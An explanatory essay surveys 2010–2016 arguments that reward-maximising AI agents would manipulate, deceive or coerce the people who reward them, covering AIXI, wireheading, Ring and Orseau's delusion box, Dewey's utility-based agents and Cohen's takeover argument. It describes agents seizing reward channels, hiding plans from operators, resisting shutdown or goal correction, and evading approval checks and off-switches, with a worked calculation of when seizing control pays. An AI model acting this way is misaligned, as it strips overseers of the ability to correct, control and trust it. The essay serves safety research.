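# Why machines that learn values from people may manipulate their teachers: the arguments of 2010 to 2016

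## What rewards, utility functions and value learners are

Value learning is the attempt to build machines that learn from people what to pursue, instead of following a goal that a programmer has fully specified. The person who supplies this information, through rewards, answers, demonstrations or ratings, is the machine's teacher. Between 2010 and 2016, a small group of theorists worked out that if the teacher's responses determine what counts as success, the machine can succeed by influencing the teacher.

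An office robot might clean during the day and receive a score out of ten from a supervisor each evening. If its designers built it to get high scores, it could get one by cleaning, but also by pushing the mess into a cupboard that the supervisor rarely opens, blocking the door until she types a ten, or spending months persuading her that a cluttered office is a creative one. Each of these methods can put the same number in the robot's memory.

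Hiding the mess is deception, which *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines as influence that aims to give someone a false belief. The supervisor still wants a clean room and scores it sincerely, but she mistakenly believes it is clean. Blocking the door is coercion. She knows the room is dirty and still wants it clean, but the ten she types no longer reflects her opinion. After the small talk, she sees the room as it is and sincerely gives it a ten because her standard has changed. Changing what the teacher wants is probably the hardest of the three to detect. Opening the cupboard reveals the deception, and talking to the supervisor privately reveals the threat, but neither check reveals that her standard has changed.

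*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that "manipulation" has no agreed definition and that its possible meanings depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* applies the word to influence that bypasses a person's rational capabilities. The early theorists tended to use it loosely, to mean influencing a teacher in any way that benefits the machine.

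### Agents, histories and expected value

The theorists shared a formalism, and Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015) gives a plain version of it. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and receives something back. Everything outside the agent, including the supervisor, is its environment. At each time step the agent takes an action $a$ and receives an observation $o$. The record so far, $h=(a_1,o_1,\dots,a_t,o_t)$, is the interaction history. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history. The agent has no other information to act on. The robot, for example, receives only camera images of the room and a number each evening.

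A rational agent, in this tradition, follows the policy

$$\pi(h)=\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(hao).$$

Here $ha$ is the history $h$ followed by action $a$, and $hao$ is that history followed by observation $o$ from the environment. The probability of observing $o$ after taking action $a$, according to the agent's own model of its environment, is $\rho(o\mid ha)$. Multiplying this probability by $v(hao)$, the value of the resulting history, and summing over all possible observations gives the action's expected value, $v(ha)$. The "arg max" picks the action with the highest expected value. The value of a history is $v(h)=u(h)+\gamma\max_a v(ha)$, which is its present utility $u(h)$ plus the value of the best next action, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

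Suppose the robot plans only one evening ahead. If it cleans, it has a four in five chance of finishing and scoring 9, and otherwise it scores 4, so the expected score is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0. If it hides the mess in the cupboard, it scores 9 unless the supervisor looks inside, which she does one evening in twenty, and then it scores 0. The expected score is 0.95 × 9 = 8.55, so the robot hides the mess, because the calculation counts a 9 the same whether the robot cleaned or hid the mess. If she opens the cupboard one evening in five, the expected score from hiding falls to 7.2 and the robot cleans.

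Numbers like these can also represent moral judgments. Hibbard gives the example of a police robot watching a gunman aim at a victim. He assigns a value to each of nine outcomes, from 0 when both people die to 1 when nobody is hit, and estimates how likely each outcome is if the robot fires and if it does not. The expected value is 0.764 for firing and 0.36 for holding fire, so the robot fires.

The utility function $u$, a rule that scores histories or states of the world, defines everything the agent is after. A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives some support for representing a person's values with one number per outcome. If someone's preferences among gambles meet four conditions (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the gambles exactly as the person does, though the theorem does not help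 anyone find that function.

The main designs in the early debate differ in what they use as $u$. A reward maximiser uses a number it receives from outside, such as the supervisor's score. Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, instead proposed agents that score the whole interaction history with a utility function. A value learner does not know which utility function is correct and treats its experience as evidence about which one is.

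### Reinforcement learning and AIXI

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Chess suits this method well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes chess programs that received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, trained by playing against themselves, and became better than the best human players.

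Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates how much reward will follow in the long run from each action in each situation. After each step, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted estimate for the best action in the new situation, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that total. The estimates settle on the right values, provided the learner keeps trying every action in every situation. For example, a robot that has never pushed rubbish into a cupboard has not learned how much reward doing so brings.

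The rules of chess fix the reward, but in the office a person sets it, and the formalism treats that person as part of the environment, among the things the agent's actions affect. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) split each perception into an ordinary observation and a reward, and remarked that humans would eventually be the environment, because we want to dictate to the agent what is good and what is wrong.

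Marcus Hutter's own agent, AIXI, became the standard specimen of a reward maximiser. It fits on one line:

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The alternating maxima and sums are the lookahead of the earlier formula, written out from the present step $k$ to the last step $m$. Each maximum selects the best action, and each sum averages over what may come back. The square bracket holds the total reward still to come. The final sum takes the place of $\rho$. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, $U$ is a universal computer that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. Only programs that reproduce the history count, so AIXI learns by discarding those that its experience has refuted. Shorter programs have more weight: a program of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1024,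 and every further bit halves the weight.

Theorists still treat AIXI as an upper bound. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, no other agent can expect more reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, though AIXI does not do best in every environment. No computer can run AIXI. Hutter designed a cut-down version, limited to programs of length $l$ and a time $t$ per step, but it needs computation on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$, which is impractical for any useful $l$.

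This hardly mattered for the arguments about teachers, and the idealisation even helped. AIXI has all the computing power and memory it needs, so if it does something its teacher would hate, the likely cause is its goal. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward combined its battery level and physical condition with marks from "teacher(s)". He then listed questions to settle before the robot was released. Several entries are marked "likely yes" or "likely no", but "Manipulate or threaten teacher to give more reward" is left without an answer.

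### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

For most jobs, nobody knows what reward to write down. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to solve this by inferring the reward from the behaviour of someone who already does the job well. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The method now works at scale. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps fitted a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and that its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

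Ng and Russell also found the central difficulty, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, put the number at infinitely many, however many demonstrations the learner sees. One family is easy to construct. Let $r(s,a)$ be the true reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, let $p(s'\mid s,a)$ be the chance that situation $s'$ comes next, and attach any number $\phi(s)$ you like to each situation. Then

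$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

produces exactly the same best behaviour as $r$. The agent collects a bonus for entering the kitchen and pays it back on leaving, so over any route the extras cancel, apart from a constant that depends only on the starting point. No amount of watching a cleaner in that building will tell $r$ from $r'$.

This would be harmless if the robot stayed in the building. But Rawat and Rust point out that rewards that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to different behaviour once the environment works differently, as it already does for a robot with abilities its teacher lacks. Researchers have found partial solutions. Watching the same person in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can determine the reward up to a constant, and some methods use further human feedback. These solutions require more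 from the teacher, so the learner depends on her more.

### What an honest learner expects to believe

A value learner needs a rule for updating its beliefs from experience, usually Bayes' rule. Suppose a robot is unsure whether its supervisor wants papers filed away or left where they lie, and gives each possibility a probability of 50 per cent. It plans to look at her own desk after she leaves. Out of 100 such supervisors, 50 would want papers filed, and 45 of those would leave a tidy desk. Of the 50 who would want papers left alone, 15 would also leave a tidy desk.

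So 60 desks are tidy, and 45 of them belong to people who want filing. A tidy desk should therefore raise the robot's belief that the owner wants filing to 75 per cent. Only 5 of the 40 untidy desks belong to people who want filing, so an untidy desk should lower the belief to 12.5 per cent. Before it looks, the robot can work out that its future beliefs average 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 50 per cent, the same as its current belief.

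The numbers are not special. For any hypothesis $H$ and any set of possible observations $e$,

$$\sum_e P(H\mid e)\,P(e)=\sum_e P(H,e)=P(H).$$

The left side is the expected future belief. Each term is the probability that $H$ is true and $e$ occurs, so summing the terms over every possible $e$ gives the probability of $H$. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. AI safety theorists named the equality after Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). Yudkowsky concluded that no plan can raise a learner's average confidence in a fixed proposition. Stuart Armstrong later adapted the equality into a condition on agents that learn values.

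The equality is about averages, so a learner may still have good reason to think its belief will probably rise. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who has seen five successes in a row and gives a hypothesis a probability of 84 per cent. A sixth success, which has a probability of about 0.80, would raise that to 90 per cent, and a failure would lower it to 60. The small rise is about four times as likely as the large fall, so the average stays at 84.

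It also holds under tampering, as long as the learner takes the tampering into account. Suppose the robot tidies the supervisor's desk and then looks at it. All 100 desks are now tidy whatever their owners want, so a tidy desk is no evidence, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 50 per cent. A robot with a cruder rule might always raise its belief to 75 per cent when it sees a tidy desk. It could then predict the change in its belief and cause it at will by tidying the desk.

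Real systems do break the equality. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, compared the confidence language models expressed at the start and end of their reasoning about event forecasts, contested value questions and paper reviews. If the equality held, the starting belief would not predict the direction of the change. They found that it did predict the change across the models and prompting methods they tried, mostly because models grew surer of whatever they already leaned towards. A second model judged how confident each text sounded, so the study measured expressed belief, and the tests did not involve learning values. The results are still a reason not to assume that a theorem about Bayesian agents describes a trained network.

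### Who worked on the question

The theorists were few and worked at different institutions. They presented many of their papers at the annual conferences on artificial general intelligence, a small series outside the mainstream of machine learning. Daniel Dewey presented his at the 2011 meeting in Mountain View, California. He was then working with the Singularity Institute, a Californian non-profit that renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Hutter taught at the Australian National University, where his student Tom Everitt also worked on the problem. Bill Hibbard came from the Space Science and Engineering Center at the University of Wisconsin. Stuart Russell, Ng's co-author in 2000, led the work at Berkeley.

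The papers of this period mostly proved results about ideal agents. A proof that deceiving the supervisor has the highest expected value shows that a perfect maximiser of her scores would deceive her. Whether a particular machine would do so depends on whether its training made it a maximiser of scores and whether it discovers how to deceive her. Nobody could test this on agents based on AIXI at the time. The strongest approximation of AIXI that Hutter could report in 2012 had taught itself to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker, and no person awards the points in those games.

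## The argument that a reward maximiser will control the people who reward it

Dewey argued in 2011 that a sufficiently able agent has a reason to control the person who rewards it. An office robot trained by reinforcement learning has reward as its only final goal. Its builders want a clean office, so they reward the robot when the office is clean. The robot cleans only to get reward, and it has no reason to clean if it can get more reward another way.

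Whether a reward maximiser can control the people who reward it depends on its abilities. A robot that can do little more than push a broom gets its best scores by cleaning, and nobody watching it could tell whether it wanted high scores or clean floors. A more capable robot could also get top scores by tricking the supervisor who scores it or taking over her keyboard. Its behaviour would change even though its goal had not. Dewey concluded that reward maximisers would often work at cross-purposes to us. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the same change with a grizzly bear that plays along with a human's games to get fish, but has no reason to continue once it understands where the fish come from.

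Others saw the problem before Dewey. Hibbard and Everitt both cite a remark on page 239 of Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) as an earlier statement of it. *Delusion Box*, an online reference entry, credits Yudkowsky with an earlier argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, which is everything between the outcome a teacher judges and the number the agent receives. Hutter's 2012 list left open whether a robot would threaten its teacher, but his later papers are firmer. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter concluded that reinforcement learning does not work well for generally intelligent agents. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter wrote that reinforcement learning gives an agent a dangerous incentive to gain power so that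 it can intervene in its own reward.

Dewey argued that the robot would still act to protect its reward once it had the keyboard and could type its own tens. Such an agent maximises reward over its whole future. Someone may take the keyboard back, or the power may fail, so the robot gains by making these events less likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues further that a machine that needs electricity and spare parts indefinitely might try to control much of the economy that supplies them. Until it could do so, it would have a reason to hide its plans from operators who might stop it.

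### When control pays

An invented example shows how much depends on the length of time over which the agent plans. Suppose honest work earns a robot 0.8 a day. Taking control of the supervisor costs five days, during which the robot earns nothing, and carries a 10 per cent risk at the outset that people will notice and shut it down for good. If it succeeds, it earns 1 a day from then on. Over $T$ days, with $T$ greater than five, the expected totals are

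$$V_{\text{honest}}=0.8\,T,\qquad V_{\text{control}}=0.9\,(T-5).$$

| Days planned for | Honest work | Taking control |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 13.5 |
| 45 | 36 | 36 |
| 100 | 80 | 85.5 |

The robot will take over if it plans more than 45 days ahead, because control then earns it more reward than cleaning does. If it plans only a month ahead, it will clean.

Ability matters as much as patience. If taking control costs $c$ days and carries a risk $p$ of shutdown, it pays when

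$$T>\frac{(1-p)\,c}{0.2-p},$$

provided $p$ is below 0.2. A more skilful robot that needs one day and runs a 1 per cent risk breaks even after little more than five days. If the risk is 20 per cent or higher, control never pays, however far ahead the robot plans.

The supervisor could encourage honesty by scoring honest work more generously. If she gives it 0.9 a day, the original robot gains nothing by taking control, however long the horizon. But if the robot gets better at hiding its plans and cuts the risk of being caught from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, control is again the better choice over any horizon longer than 55 days. Generous scores therefore protect her only while she has a fair chance of catching the robot.

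The example also assumes that the robot loses something when people shut it down. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that this depends on the sign of the rewards. It treats death as equivalent to a state that gives zero reward for ever, so an agent with positive rewards avoids death and an agent with negative rewards seeks it. Subtracting 1 from every daily reward in the example changes the robot's best plan to making someone switch it off. Over 100 days, honest work now earns −20 and taking control earns −4.5, but being shut down on the first morning earns 0. This doesn't make the robot safe, since doing something alarming might be the quickest way to get switched off, and the paper warns that a suicidal agent is a risk. It does mean that Dewey's point about self-protection holds only when the rewards make staying on better than being off.

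### The delusion box

A robot might not need the supervisor's keyboard if it could change what its own sensors report. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this possibility with an imaginary device that they called the delusion box. It sits between the agent and the rest of the world, which they called the inner environment. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a small program $d_t$ to the box. The inner environment returns an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives

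$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t).$$

At first the program leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that turns every three into a ten, or every picture of a dirty room into a picture of a clean one. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to be fairly confident that the box existed. They then compared four agents that plan the same way but differ in what they value and how they weight the future.

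The reward-seeking agent values the reward in its observations, which lies between 0 and 1. It programs the box to report 1 at every step. Ring and Orseau also worked out how confident it must be. Let $P$ be the probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward the agent would expect without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, even if the agent gets nothing when it turns out to be wrong. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if the agent gets perfect reward in every world without a box. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, when

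$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

The threshold is about 83 per cent if honest work yields an average reward of 0.8, and 50 per cent if it yields none. A high reward for honest work delays the delusion but cannot prevent it once the agent is sure enough about the box.

The goal-seeking agent receives no reward. It gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations meet some goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps, but a sequence of three observations would look the same as success. Faking the sequence then has the higher expected utility if the agent gives the box a probability above $2^{3-10}$, or 1 in 128. Removing the reward signal doesn't prevent this, because the agent's goal still refers only to what it observes.

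The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes mistakes when predicting the real world, which is complicated, so it has the box produce a sequence it can predict easily.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. The box is little use for this, because the agent learns nothing about the inner environment from a sequence it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argued that a version of this agent with full knowledge of its environment would not consistently use the box, and they expected the learning version to behave similarly. They presented all these results as statements with supporting arguments, because not all had rigorous proofs.

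They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent would have less reason to fool itself, but it would also have no reason to do what people want, such as clean the office, because its utility function values their wishes only as facts to discover.

The delusion box alters only the robot's observations. The supervisor can go on typing threes while the robot reads tens, and nobody has lied to her, threatened her or changed her mind. If the robot can easily rewrite its own readings, influencing her may be a waste of effort, unless she can switch it off.

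Ring and Orseau took up that possibility in the second half of their paper, where the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program. They considered a simple case in which the program can only stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that repeats one action and sets the box to report 0. The agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step while its original program survives, but it gets nothing after the change. The best policy for collecting reward is therefore the same as the best policy for an agent whose only goal is to preserve its program. This result is a formal counterpart to Dewey's claim about retirement, though only for an agent that already understands its environment.

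The reward-seeking agent can also defend itself better than the other two agents that use the box. It only has to falsify the reward, so it can still observe everything else accurately, including a supervisor coming to unplug it. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to falsify everything they observe, so they cannot see such a threat.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* doubts that a reward-seeking agent would gain control of the people who reward it. Such an agent does not model itself, so it may be unable to protect or improve its own hardware, and may never become superintelligent. This is a fair objection to AIXI, whose formula places the agent outside its environment. Ring and Orseau avoided the objection by putting the agent's program inside the environment, but they assumed the agent already had the understanding that a physical robot would have to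 acquire.

Curt Welch raised a related doubt in April 2011, in an online discussion of a draft of Dewey's paper. He agreed that reward maximisers would take over their own reward if they became too intelligent, but thought this might limit how intelligent machines could become. In his view, designs that did this would die out, and intelligence would stagnate until someone found a way round the problem. That is plausible for a machine that stops doing anything else once it has its reward, but less plausible for one that protects its reward, because greater intelligence would help it do so.

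### An agent in a maze

The name for this behaviour, wireheading, comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how the rats could push a button to stimulate the reward centre of their brain through a wire.

*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) includes a small demonstration, run in a web browser, in which an approximation of AIXI moves through a maze of square tiles, looking for one that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent modify its own sensors so that every later observation carries a reward of roughly 10¹⁶, the largest whole number the programming language can safely handle. The agent plans six steps ahead. It explores normally at first, but when the modification tile comes within six steps, it stops looking for the dispenser and goes straight to the modification tile.

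The distance at which the agent turns towards the tile shows the role of the horizon. At seven steps the tile has no effect on the agent's plans, and at six it outweighs everything else in the maze. But the agent could head for the tile only because its model already predicted what would happen there, so the demonstration is weak evidence about whether a machine would discover such an opportunity by itself. Aslanides designed it to illustrate the theory, and the planner followed the formula.

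After modifying itself, the agent no longer had any incentive to do anything useful, because every action now gave the maximum reward. This looks like the retirement that Dewey ruled out, but the maze contained no supervisor or anything else that could take the reward away, so the agent did not need to protect it.

### An agent that must find out where its reward comes from

Dewey's argument begins with an agent whose goal is reward. *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, *AI Magazine*, 2022) gives a version of the argument that starts with an agent trying to work out what its reward depends on.

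The office robot has always received high reward when the office was clean and someone typed a high number on the keyboard, so either could be what determines its reward. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an agent considers a detailed model of the real world where reward equals whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard in Oxford. As long as the robot only cleans, clean offices and high numbers will keep occurring together, but it can test the keyboard explanation by typing a ten while the office is dirty. If it then receives high reward, the keyboard explanation is right, and the robot will get the most reward from then on by controlling the keyboard.

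Cohen set out the six assumptions behind the argument in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Applied to the robot, they are roughly these:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works, including where its reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
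3. It has no large built-in bias against the keyboard explanation.
4. An experiment to tell the explanations apart is possible, and costs little whichever one is true.
5. If we cannot conceivably find a theoretical argument that rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

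If the first four assumptions hold, the agent thinks of the keyboard explanation, takes it seriously and tests it. Under the fifth, some course of action would probably give the agent lasting control of its reward, and under the sixth, people who tried to stop it would probably lose. Cohen and Hutter concluded in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of such an agent. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* attributes the danger to competition for resources, in which the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

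That last step requires a strong assumption about the agent's goal. If a robot is already 99.9 per cent likely to keep its keyboard secure, anything else it does can raise its expected reward by only about 0.1 per cent. A strict maximiser with an unlimited future would still pursue that gain if it outweighed the risk of a fight. An agent with a shorter horizon, or one that stops when its prospects are good enough, might leave the power stations alone.

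Cohen also looked for agents to which the argument would not apply. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards might well reject the idea that its reward comes from a memory cell in a computer, since a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to describe. Cohen did not expect this to protect people from economically useful agents, most of which would have to model the real world. A short horizon also helps, because the experiment then takes up a larger part of the time the agent cares about. The same effect keeps the robot honest at horizons below 45 days, but Cohen expected many organisations to want agents that plan further ahead.

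Two other ways to avoid the problem need special designs. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent that judges each action by the worst of the explanations it considers plausible. If the office explanation is right, typing a ten in a dirty office achieves nothing, so the pessimistic agent has no reason to try it. Cohen's boxed agent shares a sealed room with its human operator during each episode, and the episode ends if anything threatens the seal. The design is meant to support a theoretical argument that the agent cannot reach its reward channel.

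Cohen thought that simpler precautions would fail. A person could approve every action before the robot takes it, but a robot planning to seize power would already need to choose actions that looked harmless, so the person might approve them. People could also keep an off-switch, but the robot might first set up a second program to guard its reward, which would keep running after the robot was switched off. These are possibilities for a machine much more capable than its overseers. Cohen did not expect a human-level system to pose this danger, except by helping people build a more advanced one.

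He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39 per cent or more if people deploy artificial general intelligence by 2070. He reached this figure by adding up what he considered generous chances of survival and subtracting the total from 100 per cent. He allowed up to 48 per cent for laws, or some smaller group, stopping dangerous machines, and 3 per cent for a world in which almost nobody builds them carelessly. He allowed another 10 per cent for every dangerous machine that careless builders make violating at least one of his assumptions. These are personal estimates, and most of them concern politics more than the behaviour of agents.

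Critics have mostly attacked the claim that a successful agent must be trying to get reward. Cohen recounts a Twitter exchange in which he asked how an agent could master a series of unfamiliar video games without investigating what produces reward. A critic replied that people master new games by starting with ideas about what counts as success and adjusting them to each game. Cohen answered that when reward is the measure of success, looking for what causes success is the same as looking for what causes reward.

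A player who wants to win a game and a player who wants the highest score behave the same way as long as playing is the only way to score. If they find out how to edit the scoreboard, the first may regard that as cheating and refuse, while the second will edit it. Cohen's reply shows that a capable agent must learn what produces its score, but not which kind of player training will create. His critics deny that training usually creates the kind that wants the highest score.

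## The proposal to replace rewards with a utility function

Dewey's remedy was to stop sending the agent a reward. In Dewey's design, the agent carries a utility function and uses it to score whole interaction histories for itself. Let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ an action the agent is considering, and $H$ a complete history that might follow, up to the last step $m$ of the agent's life. At step $k$, a reward maximiser picks

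$$\arg\max_a\sum_H P(H\mid ha)\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m),$$

while an observation-utility maximiser, as Dewey called his agent, picks

$$\arg\max_a\sum_H P(H\mid ha)\,U(H).$$

Both agents weight each possible future by its probability, $P(H\mid ha)$, and differ only in how they value it. The reward maximiser adds up the rewards it would receive from outside, while the observation-utility maximiser calculates $U(H)$ from a rule it already has. Controlling the supervisor's keyboard therefore doesn't help the second agent unless its rule assigns value to what she types.

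The robot must store its utility function somewhere, though, and might be able to rewrite it. Dewey replied that the robot would judge any rewrite by its current function. Suppose $U$ gives one point for every day the office is clean, and the robot is planning the next 100 days. If it cleans, it expects 90 clean days. It could instead replace $U$ with a function that gives every history a million points, but then it would have no reason to clean, and the office might be clean on only five days. $U$ gives the first future 90 points and the second 5. The million points don't count, because the robot is not yet using the function that awards them. So the robot leaves $U$ alone. For the same reason, it would resist designers who wanted to correct a mistake in $U$. Steve Omohundro described this general tendency to preserve goals in 2008.

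In the April 2011 online discussion of Dewey's draft, Curt Welch objected that any real machine needs hardware to calculate utility. Such a machine has one part that computes a number and another that picks actions to make the number large, so the second part can tamper with the first. Tim Tyler, who had started the discussion, thought that building the goal into the agent made some difference, but still expected such machines to wirehead unless their designers took special care.

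Whether Welch was right depends on how the planner scores a future in which the calculator contains the new rule. It might use today's calculator, which returns 5, or it might predict the number that the altered calculator will display, which is a million. Dewey's formula describes a planner that uses today's calculator, but engineers can easily build the other sort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, gives the example of "actor–critic" systems, in which an actor chooses actions to minimise the disapproval of a separate critic. A capable actor could do that by modifying the critic.

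### Recognising a tampered sensor

The robot could also leave its utility function intact and tape a photograph of a clean office over its camera. Dewey answered that a "properly designed" utility function accounts for the reliability of the sensors. An interaction history contains actions as well as observations, so it would include the arm movements that put the photograph there. The function could then assign no value to the images that followed, so the robot would expect to gain nothing from the photograph.

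Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent fits Dewey's formula but lacks this safeguard. Its utility function depends only on observations, so the agent uses the delusion box.

The defence therefore works only if $U$ can detect tampering from a long list of motor commands and camera images, even when the tampering uses methods its designers never thought of. Bostrom suggested that $U$ could also penalise histories in which the agent did too little to get an accurate view of the world. He accepted that this could avoid wireheading in principle, but thought such a function looked "forbiddingly difficult" to specify. Everitt and Hutter also thought it very hard to predict which sequences of limb movements would corrupt a sensor.

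A proof in Dewey's draft led to another criticism. For any agent, let $U(H)$ be 1 if every action in $H$ is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. Maximising this $U$ reproduces the agent's behaviour exactly. One reader of the draft complained online that the construction was empty, because nobody can calculate $U$ without first running the original agent. Another replied that the result was still a utility maximiser. On either view, Dewey's formula alone excludes no behaviour. Even a robot that seizes the supervisor's keyboard is an observation-utility maximiser for some $U$. The argument for Dewey's design must therefore be that designers can choose a $U$ that gives the robot no reason to seize the keyboard, whereas a sufficiently able reward maximiser has that reason whatever rewards they plan to send.

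### Scoring a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) looked for a way to make self-delusion pointless without listing every form it could take. He began with the example of his own dogs, which were out of sight as he wrote. He could not hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he used his mental model of the house to judge that they were reasonably happy. Watching a film that evening would change his model of a make-believe world but not his beliefs about the kitchen.

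His agent works in two steps. It first finds the program $q$ that best explains its history, with a preference for short programs. It then applies a utility function to the internal states of that program. It cannot observe those states directly, so it averages over the sequences of states $z$ that its history allows:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Hibbard illustrated this with a miniature world that has three variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, each true or false. At every step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, except that the result is reversed one time in a hundred. The agent normally sees $s$ and $v$, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses $r$, which it cannot see. It can also replace both observations with values it chooses, which gives it a small delusion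 box.

The agent starts without a model, so its designer cannot refer to $r$ by name. The utility function instead refers to "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent must find the variable in its model that fits this description. It spends a training period exploring. The two visible variables usually repeat a seven-step pattern, but two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so they cannot track a position in that pattern. If the agent fakes its observations for a few steps and then stops, the pattern is usually at the step it would have reached anyway, so something outside the agent must be storing the position. The shortest explanation has three variables, and only one of them fits the designer's description.

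After training, the agent has a reason to leave its observations alone. Since $r$ copies the previous value of $s$, an agent that saw $s$ one step ago knows $r$ for certain and scores 1 every time. If it fakes its observations, it has to calculate $s$ without seeing it, and the random reversals make its answer less reliable over time. Under Hibbard's rules, its best guess would be right about 96 per cent of the time after 7 steps of faking, 72 per cent after 70 and 51 per cent after 350. The fake observations cannot make up for this loss, because they have no effect on $r$.

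Hibbard acknowledged that he had only shown this by example, not proved it for a broad class of agents. He did prove, under some usual assumptions, that agents offered the chance to modify their utility functions would decline. His miniature world is also a very favourable case, because the agent's actions have no effect on the hidden variables, there is no teacher, and a short phrase is enough to identify the right variable. For the physical world, he suggested specifying a person by details such as name, address and photographs, which the agent would match to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching.

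Everitt and Hutter found a gap in the argument, which they described in an appendix to their 2016 paper. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's own sensors. They divided it into an inner state $\check s$, such as the office and everyone in it, and a function $d$ that describes how the sensors distort the score. If utility depends only on $\check s$, the agent gains nothing by changing $d$. But the following is also a utility function over states of the world:

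$$u(\check s,d)=d\big(u'(\check s)\big).$$

Here $u'$ produces an accurate score and $d$ turns it into whatever the sensor reports. An agent with this function would jam its sensor at the maximum, which really would maximize its utility. A designer who writes the utility function by hand can avoid this one, but it is harder to exclude when the agent has to learn the function.

### A pool of utility functions

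Few people could write down a utility function for a good office, let alone a good society. Dewey therefore proposed a value learner that starts with a pool of candidate functions. It picks

$$\arg\max_a\sum_H P_1(H\mid ha)\sum_U P_2(U\mid H)\,U(H).$$

The first distribution, $P_1$, predicts which history will occur. The second, $P_2$, gives the probability that each candidate utility function is correct if that history occurs. The designers decide what counts as evidence about values when they choose $P_2$.

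The agent uses the probabilities it will have at the end of the history. *Value learners & wireheading*, an online post about Dewey's proposal, explains why with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but does not know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose each is equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.05. If the drone used its present probabilities, it would value a delivery to either address at 0.5 even after finding out, so finding out would only lower the total by 0.05. Dewey's formula takes into account that the drone will know the right address by then, so the drone values finding out and then delivering at 0.95, and it finds out.

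The post also points out that the value learner is an observation-utility maximiser after all. Its inner sum depends only on $H$, so it can be given a name of its own:

$$\bar U(H)=\sum_U P_2(U\mid H)\,U(H).$$

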